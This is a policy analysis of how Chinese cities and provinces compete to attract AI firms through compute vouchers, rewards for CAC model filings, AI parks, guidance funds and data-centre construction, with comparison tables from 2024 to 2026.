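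Cities differ more in their treatment of Chinese chips than in their basic rates. Hangzhou subsidises 20 per cent of spending on foreign-chip compute and 30 per cent of spending on Chinese-chip compute. A customer therefore pays 80 yuan for foreign-chip compute listed at 100 yuan, or for Chinese-chip compute listed at about 114 yuan. This means the Chinese-chip option can have a list price about 14 per cent higher and still cost the customer the same. In nearby Wenzhou, the city government's 2025 policy sets the rates at 10 per cent for foreign chips and 30 per cent for Chinese chips, so the list price can be about 29 per cent higher. Wenzhou pays at most 500,000 yuan per organisation, so a heavy user would soon lose this advantage.

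Shanghai's voucher rate is the same for all chips. The sample forms list Huawei's Ascend 910B alongside Nvidia's A100 and H100, which the US restricts from export to China, so the commission presumably expects some claims for American chips. Shanghai supports Chinese hardware separately, by paying up to 10 per cent towards projects that install domestically controlled compute, and it wants such compute to exceed 70 per cent of its total by 2027, according to its plan for the AI cloud industry (2025).

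The clearest sign of copying comes from Zhuhai, a much smaller city across the Pearl River estuary from Shenzhen. Shenzhen budgeted 500 million yuan for training vouchers and 100 million for model vouchers (Fu 2024, *500 million yuan training coupons, 100 million yuan model coupons*). Three months later, Zhuhai's draft measures on AI and robotics (2025) proposed 500 million yuan of compute vouchers, with the same rates of 50 and 60 per cent and the same limit of 10 million yuan as Shenzhen's. The main difference was that Zhuhai would give the higher rate to firms with AI services on file with the internet regulator, while Shenzhen gave it to new firms. Both cities are in Guangdong, so they may also have been following the same provincial advice.

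Shenzhen has also raised its offer. The bureau's 2024 voucher guide set a limit of 3 million yuan a year for small and medium-sized firms and 2 million for larger ones. Huanqiu (2025) reported that by February 2025 a city official was promising up to 10 million. In a draft of its 2025 plan, Hangzhou aimed to offer the cheapest compute in China. Only one city can do that, so the goal invites rivals to respond.

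The published terms do not show how much each city paid, how many firms applied or whether they would have rented the compute anyway. A generous rate may help few firms if the budget is small. Shenzhen's 500 million yuan would cover only 50 customers if each received the maximum of 10 million.

### One company's bill in three places

Limits per firm vary widely, but how much they matter depends on the size of a firm's compute bill. The table compares an established company that spends 30 million yuan on AI compute with a smaller one that spends 600,000 yuan. It shows what each would receive and still have to pay if it qualified and got the maximum rate.

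| Place and terms | Bill of 30 million yuan | Bill of 600,000 yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen: 50%, limit 10 million | Receives 10 million, pays 20 million | Receives 300,000, pays 300,000 |
| Jiangxi province: 20%, limit 1 million | Receives 1 million, pays 29 million | Receives 120,000, pays 480,000 |
| Beijing: E-Town and city vouchers together | Receives 14 million, pays 16 million | Receives 240,000, pays 360,000 |

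Shenzhen's vouchers cover half of a company's compute spending, up to 10 million yuan, so a company that spends 30 million yuan receives 10 million instead of 15 million. In Jiangxi, an inland province whose compute and data voucher rules (2026) took effect in August, the rate is 20 per cent and the limit is 1 million yuan, so the same company receives 1 million instead of 6 million. This comparison uses Jiangxi in place of the north-eastern capital because Outlook gave that city's limit but not its rate.

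In Beijing, the larger company receives support from both E-Town and the city. E-Town pays 30 per cent of the contract, or 9 million yuan. If the project falls in the city's second tier, the city's rate is 20 per cent, which would be 6 million, but the city caps its payment at 5 million. The total would then be 14 million, just under the city's limit on combined national, city and district support, which is half the cost of a contract. The smaller company gets 180,000 yuan from E-Town and, if it has a newly filed model, 60,000 from the city.

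The larger company would be 9 million yuan a year better off in Shenzhen than in Jiangxi. For the smaller company, the difference is 180,000 yuan and comes entirely from the rate, since neither limit affects it. That amount may not be enough to pay for a move.

A voucher also stops encouraging further spending once a company reaches the limit, which happens at a bill of 20 million yuan in Shenzhen and 5 million in Jiangxi. Beyond that, the company pays full price for compute. A leading AI developer would pass those points early in the year, so vouchers save it some money without affecting how much compute it rents.

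Combining subsidies in this way, which officials and companies call stacking, is sometimes deliberate policy. A 2025 draft for Beijing's "sub-centre", a new administrative district in the east of the city, offered a 30 per cent subsidy, capped at 500,000 yuan, and promised to recommend firms for city and national vouchers too. Shanghai also recommends firms for a national voucher. Shenzhen lets a project take money from several programmes only if the total is no more than half the contract's value, according to the bureau's 2026 checklist.

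A firm gets nothing extra when two levels of government share the cost of one subsidy, though this can look like stacking. The south-eastern city of Quanzhou issued measures in December 2025 under which the city and the county each pay half of a single 30 per cent subsidy of at most 300,000 yuan. Hangzhou and its districts also share the cost of their vouchers.

Shanghai allows the most generous combination, under which a young company could pay nothing for compute for a year. Such a company has no reason to bargain over the price or rent fewer chips, which may be why the commission asks for audits and logs. In the AI towns, qualifying firms can get vouchers worth 1 million yuan each for compute, models and training data, covering up to 100 per cent of the cost.

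### Vouchers for models and data

Cities offer model vouchers to the many companies that want to use an AI model but don't plan to train one. The vouchers pay for access to a finished model over the internet or for a copy to run privately. Shanghai pays half the cost, up to 5 million yuan. It now also calls these "token vouchers", after tokens, the small units of text that developers use to price their models.

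Shenzhen pays 30 per cent, normally up to 1 million yuan and never more than 2 million. The city's industry and information technology bureau says the model must be on file with the national internet regulator. The user receives the money, whereas the provider redeems a training voucher. Hohhot has 20 million yuan a year for model vouchers.

Model vouchers are less useful for building a local AI industry. A factory in Hohhot might spend its voucher on a model from Hangzhou or Beijing, so Hohhot's money would go to a developer in a rival city. The voucher could still be worth the cost to Hohhot if the factory became more productive.

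Corpus vouchers and data vouchers subsidise training material. Shanghai covers 30 per cent of a purchase, up to 5 million yuan, and its sample forms include medical papers and CT scans. Jiangxi's data vouchers cover 10 per cent, up to 500,000 yuan. Sometimes the money goes to the data supplier. Under the city government's 2026 corpus voucher rules, Shenzhen gives companies between 400,000 and 1 million yuan for opening very large datasets to others, such as 2,000 hours of audio or video.

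Under the same rules, Shenzhen rejects applicants that pay no tax in the city, have no fixed office, insure no local staff and do no real business there, but only if all four are true. A branch with a rented room and little else might pass this test, though officials could still reject it for other reasons.

### What Outlook's reporters found

In May 2026, *Outlook Weekly*, a magazine of the state news agency Xinhua, published an investigation of cities that use cheap compute to attract companies. For *Beware Involution in Attracting Investment with Compute*, Wang Shengzhi, Zhu Cheng and Lu Huadong (2026) interviewed local officials, managers of state-owned firms and company executives, many of them in the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai. They named two executives but none of the officials or state-firm managers, and did not say how many interviews they conducted.

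The article is good evidence that certain problems exist, since people who run these programmes described them. It cannot show how common the problems are, and outsiders cannot check a story about an unnamed city. The reporters were also arguing that cities should spend less on compute and give AI companies more chances to try out their products.

The officials said they knew AI policy should suit local conditions, but they were afraid of falling behind as neighbouring cities kept raising their subsidies and building more capacity. One city in the delta was strong in manufacturing and had little need for AI compute. It copied its neighbours' vouchers and then could not give some of them away. These accounts fit the idea that officials imitate rivals to protect themselves, though none of the officials quoted mentioned promotion.

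Another place had built a large computing centre although local demand came to less than a third of its capacity. Some retellings of the article add that utilisation was below 30 per cent, but Outlook gives no such figure. Low local demand does not necessarily mean low utilisation, because a centre can rent its chips to customers elsewhere. Total demand was also rising fast. Outlook reports that China's AI models processed more than 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, about 40 per cent more than three months earlier. The centre may have been in the wrong place or had the wrong chips.

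State-owned firms bear a cost that voucher budgets leave out. The head of one such firm told Outlook that a main purpose of its computing centre was to help the government attract companies. Private operators refused to supply compute as cheaply as the government wanted, so the state-owned firm had to. The subsidy went to the users, and the firm covered its running costs but not depreciation, the yearly loss in value of its equipment.

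That loss can be large. Outlook gives no amounts, but suppose a firm pays 100 million yuan for servers that last five years. If rents exactly cover power, staff and repairs, the firm still loses 20 million a year as the servers lose value. The city might report only 5 million yuan of vouchers for that centre, when the public sector's real cost was 25 million.

Vouchers can also attract the wrong companies. The head of one government department said that some firms set up branches just for the subsidy, and that officials eager for investment found it hard to judge whether such firms could help the local economy. An official at an eastern city's planning agency worried about AI companies that take public money and then fail or disappear, since these companies own few assets the city could seize.

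The central government has tried to limit the building of computing centres by local governments and state-owned firms, partly through "window guidance", informal instructions that officials expect others to follow. Outlook found two ways around it. In some places, a private company builds or leases the centre and helps attract firms. In others, a state-owned firm buys servers and rents them out without formally building a centre. One state-firm manager in eastern China openly said that this avoided the guidance, put less strain on the firm's cash and left it owning the chips.

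The investigation's most important finding for forecasts of a unified AGI effort is that cities were getting around central instructions on compute, which such an effort would need to gather. However, these instructions were informal guidance about ordinary investment, not an order on a matter that the leadership saw as vital. A state-owned firm that cannot cover its depreciation might even be glad to sell its chips to a national project.

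Compute subsidies seem to attract some companies. The head of a software company in Jiangsu, the province next to Shanghai, told the reporters that Shanghai had offered the company subsidies and found it partners in the compute business. The company set up a joint venture there.

A chip-design software firm from Suzhou, in Jiangsu, moved its headquarters to Shanghai early in 2026 for other reasons. Yao Feng, its deputy general manager, credited the city's concentration of related industry and its help in arranging pilot projects, where customers could try the software. Yao said companies need opportunities more than compute policies. Outlook heard similar views from others, including an executive at a steel company. Executives may prefer not to say that they moved for a subsidy, but a chip-design software firm does have good reason to want customers nearby.

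Local governments kept competing after the warning. In July 2026 Shanghai offered up to 40 million yuan to companies that rent compute for industrial AI, Yicai Global (2026) reported. In voucher rules that took effect in August, Jiangxi's provincial government encouraged its cities to design their own schemes.

Some local governments have become more careful, though. E-Town kept its 30 per cent rate and its limit of 20 million yuan per firm, but it now sends auditors to check the finances of successful applicants. It relied on a review by experts for the previous round, which covered the second half of 2025.

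### The case for vouchers

Vouchers make it cheaper for a small company to start working with AI. It can rent chips for a few months to test an idea, without buying servers it may never need again. The Foreign Policy Research Institute puts the typical voucher at about $140,000 to $200,000, enough to help train a small specialised model or cover part of the cost of running one. The institute argues that vouchers help spread AI through the economy, which may matter more for national power than having the best model.

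Vouchers can also put idle chips to use. Once a city has paid for a computing centre, serving one more customer costs little beyond electricity and staff. In its 2025 policy on the compute economy, Yuzhong, a district of Chongqing, describes its subsidy as a way to "absorb" computing resources. For the country as a whole, selling time on existing chips cheaply is better than leaving them idle. But the extra customers may make the centre look successful and encourage the city to build another.

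The central government also supports the aim. In 2026 the industry ministry started a campaign to give small and medium-sized firms affordable compute. A notice from Shanghai's data bureau (2026) cites the campaign as one of its grounds. A city that issues vouchers may therefore be doing what one ministry asks, even if neighbouring cities see this as competition.

The voucher budgets are small compared with the cost of frontier AI. Those of Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Hohhot total 1.4 billion yuan, or about $195 million at the exchange rate in Shanghai's announcement. The Tianwan site in the AI 2027 scenario would cost roughly 400 times as much, so cancelling all four programmes would free little money for such a project. The computing centres behind the vouchers could matter more, because they contain chips that Beijing might want for a national project.

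## Model-filing records and the rewards cities pay for them

Beijing's city government reserves one tier of its compute vouchers for companies whose AI models have recently passed a filing or registration with the internet authorities. Other local governments pay companies cash for passing the filing. Filing (*bei'an*) is the approval that a generative AI service needs from the national internet regulator, the CAC, before it opens to the public. The CAC uses it to control security risks and harmful output, but cities now also cite the number of approvals they have as evidence of a strong AI industry.

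### From self-assessment to filing number

The basic rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI, took effect in August 2023. They require services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a safety assessment and complete a filing. The regulations do not define these phrases. In practice, the phrases cover every AI service open to the Chinese public, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026).

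A company starts by testing its model and writing a security self-assessment. It also prepares a service agreement, rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The provincial internet office goes through these materials with the company and tests the model, sometimes over several rounds. It then passes the application to the CAC, according to the Guangzhou industry bureau's guide for applicants. If the CAC approves, it publishes the model's filing number on its website. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the offline rounds with the provincial office, so local officials may have informal influence over how fast an application moves.

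Since November 2025 the testing has followed a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which sets requirements for training data, the model and the safeguards around it. The standard is formally only a recommendation, but Pi and colleagues say applicants have to meet it in practice. They also doubt that officials can fully verify applicants' detailed submissions.

Regulators have repeatedly extended the rules, from recommendation algorithms in 2022 to AI services that imitate human companions in 2026, according to the law firm Han Kun (2026). The rules on these services took effect in July, according to the law firm Merits & Tree (2026).

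A company that builds a product on somebody else's filed model goes through a simpler process called registration (*dengji*). Suppose a travel agency makes a trip planner that sends its users' questions to a chatbot developer's model. The developer needs a filing from the CAC, but the agency only has to register the planner with its local internet office and show users the name and number of the model behind the planner.

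China also has an older, separate registry for algorithms, including those that recommend videos or rank search results. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations there in November 2025. Treating that figure as the number of approved AI models would overstate the number several times over.

### What local governments pay

Chongqing offers 500,000 yuan to companies that win a CAC model filing "for the first time", under a policy that five city agencies issued in December 2025. The offer runs until the end of 2027.

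Haizhu, the Guangzhou district that later opened its own AI bureau, went further in June 2024. Its rules, which the technology news site Laoyaoba published, provide "a one-off reward of up to 1 million yuan" for a company's first national model filing. An algorithm filing earns up to 200,000 yuan. A company that completes both filings gets no more than the higher amount.

Haizhu's rent subsidy can be worth more than the reward. An ordinary AI company qualifies only if its revenue passes 20 million yuan in its first year in the district, 50 million in the second and 100 million in the third. A subsidiary set up there by a company with a filed model can miss those targets and still have up to 60 per cent of its rent paid, to a limit of 800,000 yuan a year, which could come to 2.4 million yuan over three years. For these subsidiaries, the district accepts the CAC's approval of the parent company's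 model in place of commercial results.

In Wuhan, the East Lake High-tech Zone supports "compliant filing of models and algorithms" and singles out first filings, according to the text published by ijiwei, a technology news site. Only companies registered in the zone can apply. The zone cites the national regulations on fair competition, which limit local favouritism, and presents its measures as support for technological progress.

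Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen pays up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm. If the city does pay for each one, a company could collect the reward repeatedly. The first-filing rule in Chongqing and Haizhu prevents this.

Some cities also subsidise customers only if they choose a filed model, so a developer without a filing misses out on subsidised customers as well as any reward. Beijing's economy bureau required users of its 2024 model vouchers to choose a model "filed with the CAC", and Shenzhen has a similar condition.

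These rewards are small by the industry's standards. If every model filed in China by October 2026 had earned Chongqing's 500,000 yuan, the total would have been about 620 million yuan, close to Shanghai's budget for compute vouchers alone. But 500,000 yuan could cover much of what a start-up spends on preparing an application.

### How approvals became achievements

Model filings would suit the kind of promotion contest that Zhou describes, because a national agency grants them and anyone can count them. Officials publicise the filings, though it is unknown whether they help an official's career.

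Beijing's city government announced in January 2026 that the city had more than 200 filed models, or 30 per cent of the national total (*Beijing Ranks First Nationwide*, 2026). That share looks slightly high, because 30 per cent of the 748 filings nationwide at the end of 2025 would be 224, and Beijing had reached only 216 by late February. The government may have used an older national total.

Beijing's annual government report also cited the city's lead in filed models, according to a Xinhua review of local government meetings that month. Zhejiang and Guangdong chose other favourable figures. Zhejiang reported AI industry revenue of about 680 billion yuan, and Guangdong reported 147 specialised small AI firms, the most of any province.

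The officials who screen models also help companies get them approved. At a February press conference that included Beijing's internet office, the city credited one-to-one guidance with cutting the average filing time to two months (GMT8 Press, 2026, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*). Shanghai's internet office issued the city's measures to promote large models (2023) jointly with the economic, planning, science and finance departments. Guidance can improve applications without making the test easier. But it also gives a local safety office a share of the responsibility for the industry's growth, although the CAC still makes the final decision.

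State media encourage the same reading of the numbers. People's Daily (2025) treated the rise in filings as a sign that people were using Chinese models more at work and at home. Xinhua's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026) used Beijing's and Shanghai's totals to illustrate their leading positions.

### How many models, and where

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) began publishing its list in April 2024. The annual figures in the table come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Those for 2024 are calculated from the increase during 2025. The summer totals come from Yicai's July and September 2026 reports, and the latest totals come from the CAC's announcement of 20 November 2026.

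| Date | Models filed | Products registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The number of filed models has quadrupled in less than two years, and the pace is still rising. The CAC approved 48 services in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and 133 in September and October.

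Most filings come from three places. The figures below are running totals from local internet offices, as reported by Xinhua, Beijing Daily (2026), Cailian Press (2026) and Yicai. The Yicai reports cover Shanghai in July and Guangdong on 11 and 24 November.

| Place | Summer 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 259 (23 July) | 325 (28 October) |
| Shanghai | 169 (end of June), 187 (27 July) | 213 (11 November) |
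| Guangdong | Not given | 230 (11 November), 266 (24 November) |

Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong had about 60 per cent of the country's model filings in the autumn. The other 28 provincial-level regions averaged roughly 17 each. Chongqing, one of those 28, is using its reward to try to catch up, but Shenzhen and Haizhu pay for filings in Guangdong, which already has many.

Rankings depend heavily on the date of the count, because local offices announce approvals in batches. In Xinhua's figures, Beijing was 90 filings ahead of Shanghai, but the Shanghai figure was more than three weeks older than the Beijing one. By 27 July the gap was about 70. Guangdong added 36 filings in a single announcement in November.

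Registrations are even harder to compare because each local office handles its own. Beijing had 195 on 23 July and 352 by 19 November, after a single batch of 106. Guangdong had 47 in April. Differences in processing speed between local offices could explain part of that gap.

### What the totals leave out

A filing is permission to offer a service, and the tests for it assess safety. The CAC's totals count a narrow medical assistant the same as a general model that competes with the best in the world. Beijing's 259 filings included general models, models for single industries and models small enough to run on a phone. None of these totals shows how much compute a developer used or has.

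Filing counts are a poor measure of ability, as the algorithm registry shows. Pi and colleagues found that in November 2025 Tencent had 33 entries, ByteDance 23 and Baidu 19. DeepSeek had only two, despite the success of its R1 model.

A model's presence on a city's list can also be a misleading sign of local research. Shanghai's filings include Apple Intelligence, the AI features on the American company's devices, according to a Yicai headline from July. That filing has more to do with how Apple enters the Chinese market than with research in Shanghai.

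The totals also don't appear to subtract services that have closed. Companies are supposed to cancel their filings when they shut a service, but the CAC's total for October 2026 equals the total for the end of 2025 plus every approval since, so the regulator did not subtract any services that closed in those ten months. The rules apply to public services, so a laboratory can train a powerful model for its own use without filing it, and a secret national AGI project could make great progress without adding to the count.

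### Have the rewards produced trivial filings?

There is no direct evidence that companies have filed models just to collect rewards. The local rules and official totals do not identify any such model. Pi and colleagues report that subsidies help attract AI firms, but they deliberately do not assess how well the system works.

Cities pay on approval, whether or not anyone uses the model, so a company could fine-tune an open model for some minor purpose, get it through the safety tests and claim the money. In the algorithm registry, 76 per cent of organisations have only one entry. This may be because many small firms filed once for a reward, or because most small firms have only one product.

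The legal duty to file better explains most of the growth. Companies that don't file risk fines and the removal of their service, and some app stores require an algorithm registration number before they will list a new app. When a company has to file anyway, the reward costs the city money without changing what the company does, except perhaps where it registers.

Registering a product in Beijing is easier than filing a model, and it can also qualify a firm for the city's compute vouchers. Beijing's registrations rose by about 80 per cent between late July and mid-November. But registrations across China rose by 60 per cent between the end of June and the end of October, so much of Beijing's increase may be part of a national boom. A proper test of the rewards would compare similar cities before and after one of them introduced a reward, and check how many people used the newly filed models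 a year later.

### Local money, central approval

Cheng and Lim offer a way to understand why a city would pay companies to comply with a national rule. Their paper, published by the European Corporate Governance Institute, examines the state as an investor in private AI firms, their regulator and a buyer of their products. They read company charters, procurement contracts and policy documents, and studied firms including Baidu, Tencent and Huawei.

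Cheng and Lim find that when the state invests in firms, it usually holds a minority stake and leaves daily management to the founders. When it buys from firms, it restricts what they can do with government data, so many rely on other data to develop their products. The central government sets regulatory aims, and local governments use subsidies, tax relief and cheap land to persuade private firms to follow them. Cheng and Lim call this incentive-based regulation. They do not try to measure its effects, and a subsidy that matches a national aim may still have a purely local motive.

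Filing rewards are a clearer example than most, since a company gets the money only after doing what the CAC requires. The city may only want more AI firms than its neighbour, but it is paying companies to submit their models to national inspection, at no cost to the CAC.

Local competition can also weaken national control, as in several cases Cheng and Lim describe. Wuhan allowed Baidu to run fully driverless taxis in 2022, before China had national legislation on liability for accidents. Shenzhen let the delivery company Meituan test commercial drones from 2021, two years before the national aviation regulator gave formal approval. In both cities, officials attracted an ambitious firm by letting it move ahead of national rules. They cannot do the same with a model filing, because the CAC makes the decision.

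Filing serves both central control and local rivalry. If Beijing pursued a unified AGI effort, the CAC's records would help it find developers, and the CAC's power to withhold approval would give it some leverage over them. That leverage applies to releasing products in China and would not by itself give the central government a company's chips or researchers. For now, the CAC is approving more separate services every month.

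## Case studies of cities and provinces building AI parks, funds and data centres

Compute vouchers and filing rewards rarely cost a city more than a few hundred million yuan a year. Local governments commit far more when they prepare land, buy shares in companies and build data centres, and these investments are much harder to undo. Hangzhou, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hefei, the province of Guizhou and, later, Jiujiang have used some of these methods, with very different results.

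### How an AI park works

An AI park is a site that a local government develops for AI companies, often with a state-owned developer. The administration of Lin-gang, a special economic area of Shanghai, runs one with the state-owned Lingang Group, according to the Shanghai government's *Lingang Infinity Isle* (2024). The park covers about half a square kilometre, and its main attraction is infrastructure for moving data across borders, such as dedicated international internet lines.

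Local governments often offer cheap land to attract companies. Dongguan, a manufacturing city next to Shenzhen, wants companies to make AI servers, the computers that hold AI chips, on Nizhou, an island in the town of Shatian. The city government's *Implementation Plan for the High-Quality Development of the AI Server Industry* (July 2026) allows the opening price in land auctions for server projects to be as low as 70 per cent of the official benchmark. Priority projects can bid with a deposit of 10 per cent of the opening price, and can provide a bank guarantee instead of cash.

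Smaller companies can move into ready-made buildings. In August, Dongguan's investment bureau presented its offer in Shenzhen, as Zeng Yijing and Zhao Yuan (2026) reported in *Dongguan AI Industry Salon Comes to Shenzhen*. The bureau promised 332 hectares of standard factories, 900,000 square metres of incubator space with shared laboratories, and flats for staff. Companies could also apply for vouchers to use the city's public compute for free. The city has reserved energy and pollution allowances for the island. A large factory cannot operate without these allowances, so they may matter more to it than the price of land.

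Parks for software firms need much less land. Shanghai's Mosu Space, an incubator for developers of large models, opened in Xuhui district in 2023. It houses the developers in the same buildings and gives them shared compute, data and model testing. A start-up with ten employees can use these services in place of equipment and specialist staff it could not afford. The city hopes the companies will also become one another's customers.

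Most parks also look for an anchor tenant, a large company whose suppliers will follow it. Dongguan's officials call these companies "chain leaders" and have reserved plots of 20 to 33 hectares for them. The city already has an example in Dongkeng, a town of 24 square kilometres. The town's server industry grew in three years from one leading company to 116 firms with a combined output of more than 35 billion yuan, according to Huang Jiafeng (2026) in *Dongkeng's AI Server Cluster Wins Provincial Honour*. The anchor, Yuantu, passed 30 billion yuan on its own, so the town would lose most of the industry if Yuantu left.

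### How a guidance fund works

A guidance fund typically buys minority stakes in companies and can get its money back, whereas a voucher does not have to be repaid. The government usually puts in part of the fund's capital, and a fund manager raises the rest from state-owned companies, banks or private investors.

The central government encourages provinces to set up such funds. American Affairs reports that its National AI Industry Investment Fund has 60 billion yuan, and that provinces usually have to commit their own money to get access to national capital. Even a province with few AI companies therefore has a financial reason to invest in AI, because it would otherwise miss out on central money.

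Local governments also want the funds to invest locally. Suppose a city puts 200 million yuan into a fund of 1 billion and requires the manager to invest one and a half times the city's share locally. The manager must invest 300 million yuan in the city and can invest the other 700 million anywhere. If the city has few promising start-ups, the easiest solution is to back an outside company that agrees to open a branch there. A company that takes money from three cities on these terms may have to open three branches, even if it has no work for them.

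Dongguan's plan openly uses this method, with funds that will invest in companies inside and outside the city to get them to open factories, regional headquarters or research centres in Dongguan. The city also intends to loosen its definition of local reinvestment, let funds run for longer and protect managers from blame for honest failures. Looser rules could reduce unnecessary branches, but they also make it harder to hold anyone responsible for a bad investment.

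The fund eventually has to sell its shares, which investors call an exit. It can sell them on a stock exchange after the company lists, to another investor, or back to the founders. If none of these is possible before the fund's term ends, the city may be left with shares it cannot sell.

Announced fund sizes vary widely and seldom match the amount invested. Dongguan's plan refers to a group of AI funds worth 20 billion yuan. Hohhot has a 3 billion yuan fund for computing, AI and data, according to Lian. American Affairs puts a planned Hangzhou fund at $13 billion, but it also repeats the inflated total for the city's vouchers, so its fund figure may also be unreliable. Jiujiang set up a 2 billion yuan fund and had invested 1.085 billion yuan by June 2026, according to Zhang Lulu and Xu Wuxin (2026). That money went mainly to power and computing infrastructure, so even the amount invested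 is a poor guide to how much AI companies received.

### Six places compared

The table compares the six places, using information mostly from American Affairs and Xinhua. Guizhou's results come from The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026).

| Place | What it had before | What it built | Who paid | Firms and results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou | Alibaba, Zhejiang University | Zhejiang Lab, compute subsidies | City, province and Alibaba | Home of DeepSeek and the robot maker Unitree |
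| Shanghai | Chip, car and drug industries | AI parks, a model incubator, computing centres | City, districts and state-owned firms | 394 larger AI firms with output of 637 billion yuan in 2025 |
| Shenzhen | Electronics suppliers, BYD, DJI | Peng Cheng Laboratory, a local AI fund | City and province | 34 listed robotics companies |
| Hefei | A leading science university | Chip plants | City-owned investors and partners | Nexchip and ChangXin, both now listed |
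| Guizhou | Hydropower and a cool climate | More than 50 data centres | Province and technology companies | Huawei, Tencent and Apple came; wages grew slowly |
| Jiujiang | A strong power supply | Poyang Lake computing centre | City fund, partly | Too early to judge |

The institutions and companies each place already had explain much of its later AI development. Hangzhou's Zhejiang Lab began in 2017 as a joint venture between the province, Zhejiang University and Alibaba, and few other cities had partners of that quality. In Shenzhen, BYD and DJI were already large companies before the national AI plan. American Affairs counts more than 57,000 robotics-related enterprises in Shenzhen, but the definition must be very broad, since only nine are unicorns (private start-ups worth at least $1 billion).

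Shanghai combined existing industries with very fast construction. Lin-gang's computing capacity grew from 3 EFLOPS in early 2023 to more than 40 EFLOPS in eight centres, over a third of the city's total, according to the Lin-gang Special Area Administration's *Lin-gang powers Shanghai's push to become computing hub*. Fudan University's *Advancing AI as a "Nascent Industry"* (2026) recounts that Xi Jinping visited Shanghai in April 2025 and urged it to sum up its experience with large models and set an example for other regions. Three months later, Xi asked whether every province really had to develop AI and computing power. Officials could therefore cite Xi to justify either copying Shanghai or refusing to.

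Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, has relied most heavily on buying shares. In 2020, investors led by its state-owned companies put 7 billion yuan into NIO, an electric car maker that was short of cash, and NIO based its Chinese headquarters in the city. City-owned investors also helped found Nexchip, which makes chips for other companies, and ChangXin, which makes memory chips. Xinhua reports that both sold shares on stock exchanges in July 2026, and that ChangXin became the most valuable company on the mainland market. Nexchip is adding a phase worth 35.5 billion yuan, which is due to start production in the fourth quarter.

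Guizhou, a poor and mountainous province in the south-west, had almost no AI research and concentrated on hosting other companies' servers. In the Gui'an development zone, the local power company built five substations and 130 dedicated lines for data centres. In July 2026, residents told visiting AFP reporters that the area had new roads, two universities and jobs close to home.

Province-wide figures are less encouraging. The Straits Times, which carried the AFP report, cites DSET, a Taiwanese research institute, which found that Guizhou's economy grew by an average of 7.4 per cent a year over the past decade while its wage growth was second to last in the country. Guizhou's debts are also among the heaviest of any province relative to revenue. Data centres can't be responsible for all of that debt, because the province also borrowed heavily for roads and bridges. But the wage figures suggest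 that data centres alone have not made Guizhou's workers much richer.

Jiujiang, in Jiangxi province, made AI a core industry in a plan for 2026 to 2028, about a decade after the pioneers. It offers compute subsidies, cheaper power, an industry fund and a computing centre, and expects to train more than 1,000 digital specialists by 2027. Its strongest attraction is plentiful electricity, but Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offer that on a much larger scale.

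### The 2026 projects in small places

By the summer of 2026, towns and counties were winning projects that large cities had wanted, according to *Backlash vs boom* (Frank Chen, South China Morning Post, 2026). The table shows some of the announcements and the last reported progress on each.

| Place | Announced cost | Main investor | Stage reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shatian, Guangdong | 100 billion yuan | Companies, funds and the city of Dongguan | Recruiting firms, August 2026 |
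| Rudong, Jiangsu | More than 35 billion yuan | China Telecom | Deals announced, August 2026 |
| Chengguan, Gansu | 6 billion yuan | Not given | Construction began, April 2026 |
| Jiashan, Zhejiang | 5 billion yuan | Not given | First phase open, July 2026 |
| Taizhou, Jiangsu | 1 billion yuan | China Mobile | Construction began, spring 2026 |

These announcements add up to about 147 billion yuan, but only Jiashan's 5 billion yuan centre had even partly opened. The Rudong figures come from the Nantong government's *Rudong lands 35 billion yuan in new AI computing deals* (2026). Those for Chengguan, a district of Lanzhou, come from Seetao's *6 billion! Lanzhou WanP Intelligent Computing Center starts construction* (2026), and those for Taizhou come from the Jiangsu government's *One-Billion-Yuan AI Computing Center Project Launched in Taizhou* (2026).

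English-language coverage of Shatian is misleading about its size and purpose. Chen describes a 9,000-acre data and computing park, but the Chinese reports give the area as 9,000 *mu*, which is 600 hectares or about 1,500 acres. The city plans to use the island mainly for factories that make servers and their parts.

The 100 billion yuan is also a target for total investment on the island by 2030, including whatever companies spend on their own plants. The city's firm commitment is much smaller. It plans to provide 5 billion yuan over five years for the server industry in all of Dongguan, starting with a 500 million yuan trial that replaces some grants with shares, investment funds or convertible bonds, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. In mid-September, Zeng Yijing (2026) still described the island's role in the future tense in *What New Business Does AI Server Demand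 Bring Dongguan Firms?*

Dongguan already has a server industry to build on. *Dongguan Issues a Dedicated Server Policy* (Song Jie, 2026) reports that the city made nearly 600,000 servers in 2025, about a tenth of the national total, and that suppliers in the city can provide 95 per cent of the components. Some local suppliers' profits more than tripled in the first half of 2026, before the island had contributed anything. To reach its goal of 500 billion yuan of output by 2030, the city would still need growth of about 38 per cent a year from a base of nearly 100 billion.

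The first phase of the data centre in Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, provides 15 EFLOPS, and the second phase will double that. Zhitongcaijing (2026) puts the total for Zhejiang province at 193 EFLOPS, so Jiashan has about 8 per cent of it. The province is building a platform to monitor and share its capacity, which could make it easier for companies elsewhere to use Jiashan's chips.

Some older announcements were far more ambitious. Hu Fan and Guo Jie (2025) reported that Putuo, an island district in the same province, planned in February 2025 to have one million PFLOPS by 2030. That is five times what all of Zhejiang had in July 2026 and nearly half of China's total. The first phase was to be 6,000 PFLOPS, or 0.6 per cent of the goal. The district chief and four deputies formed a committee to lead the project, but a target of this size is hard to take seriously as a forecast.

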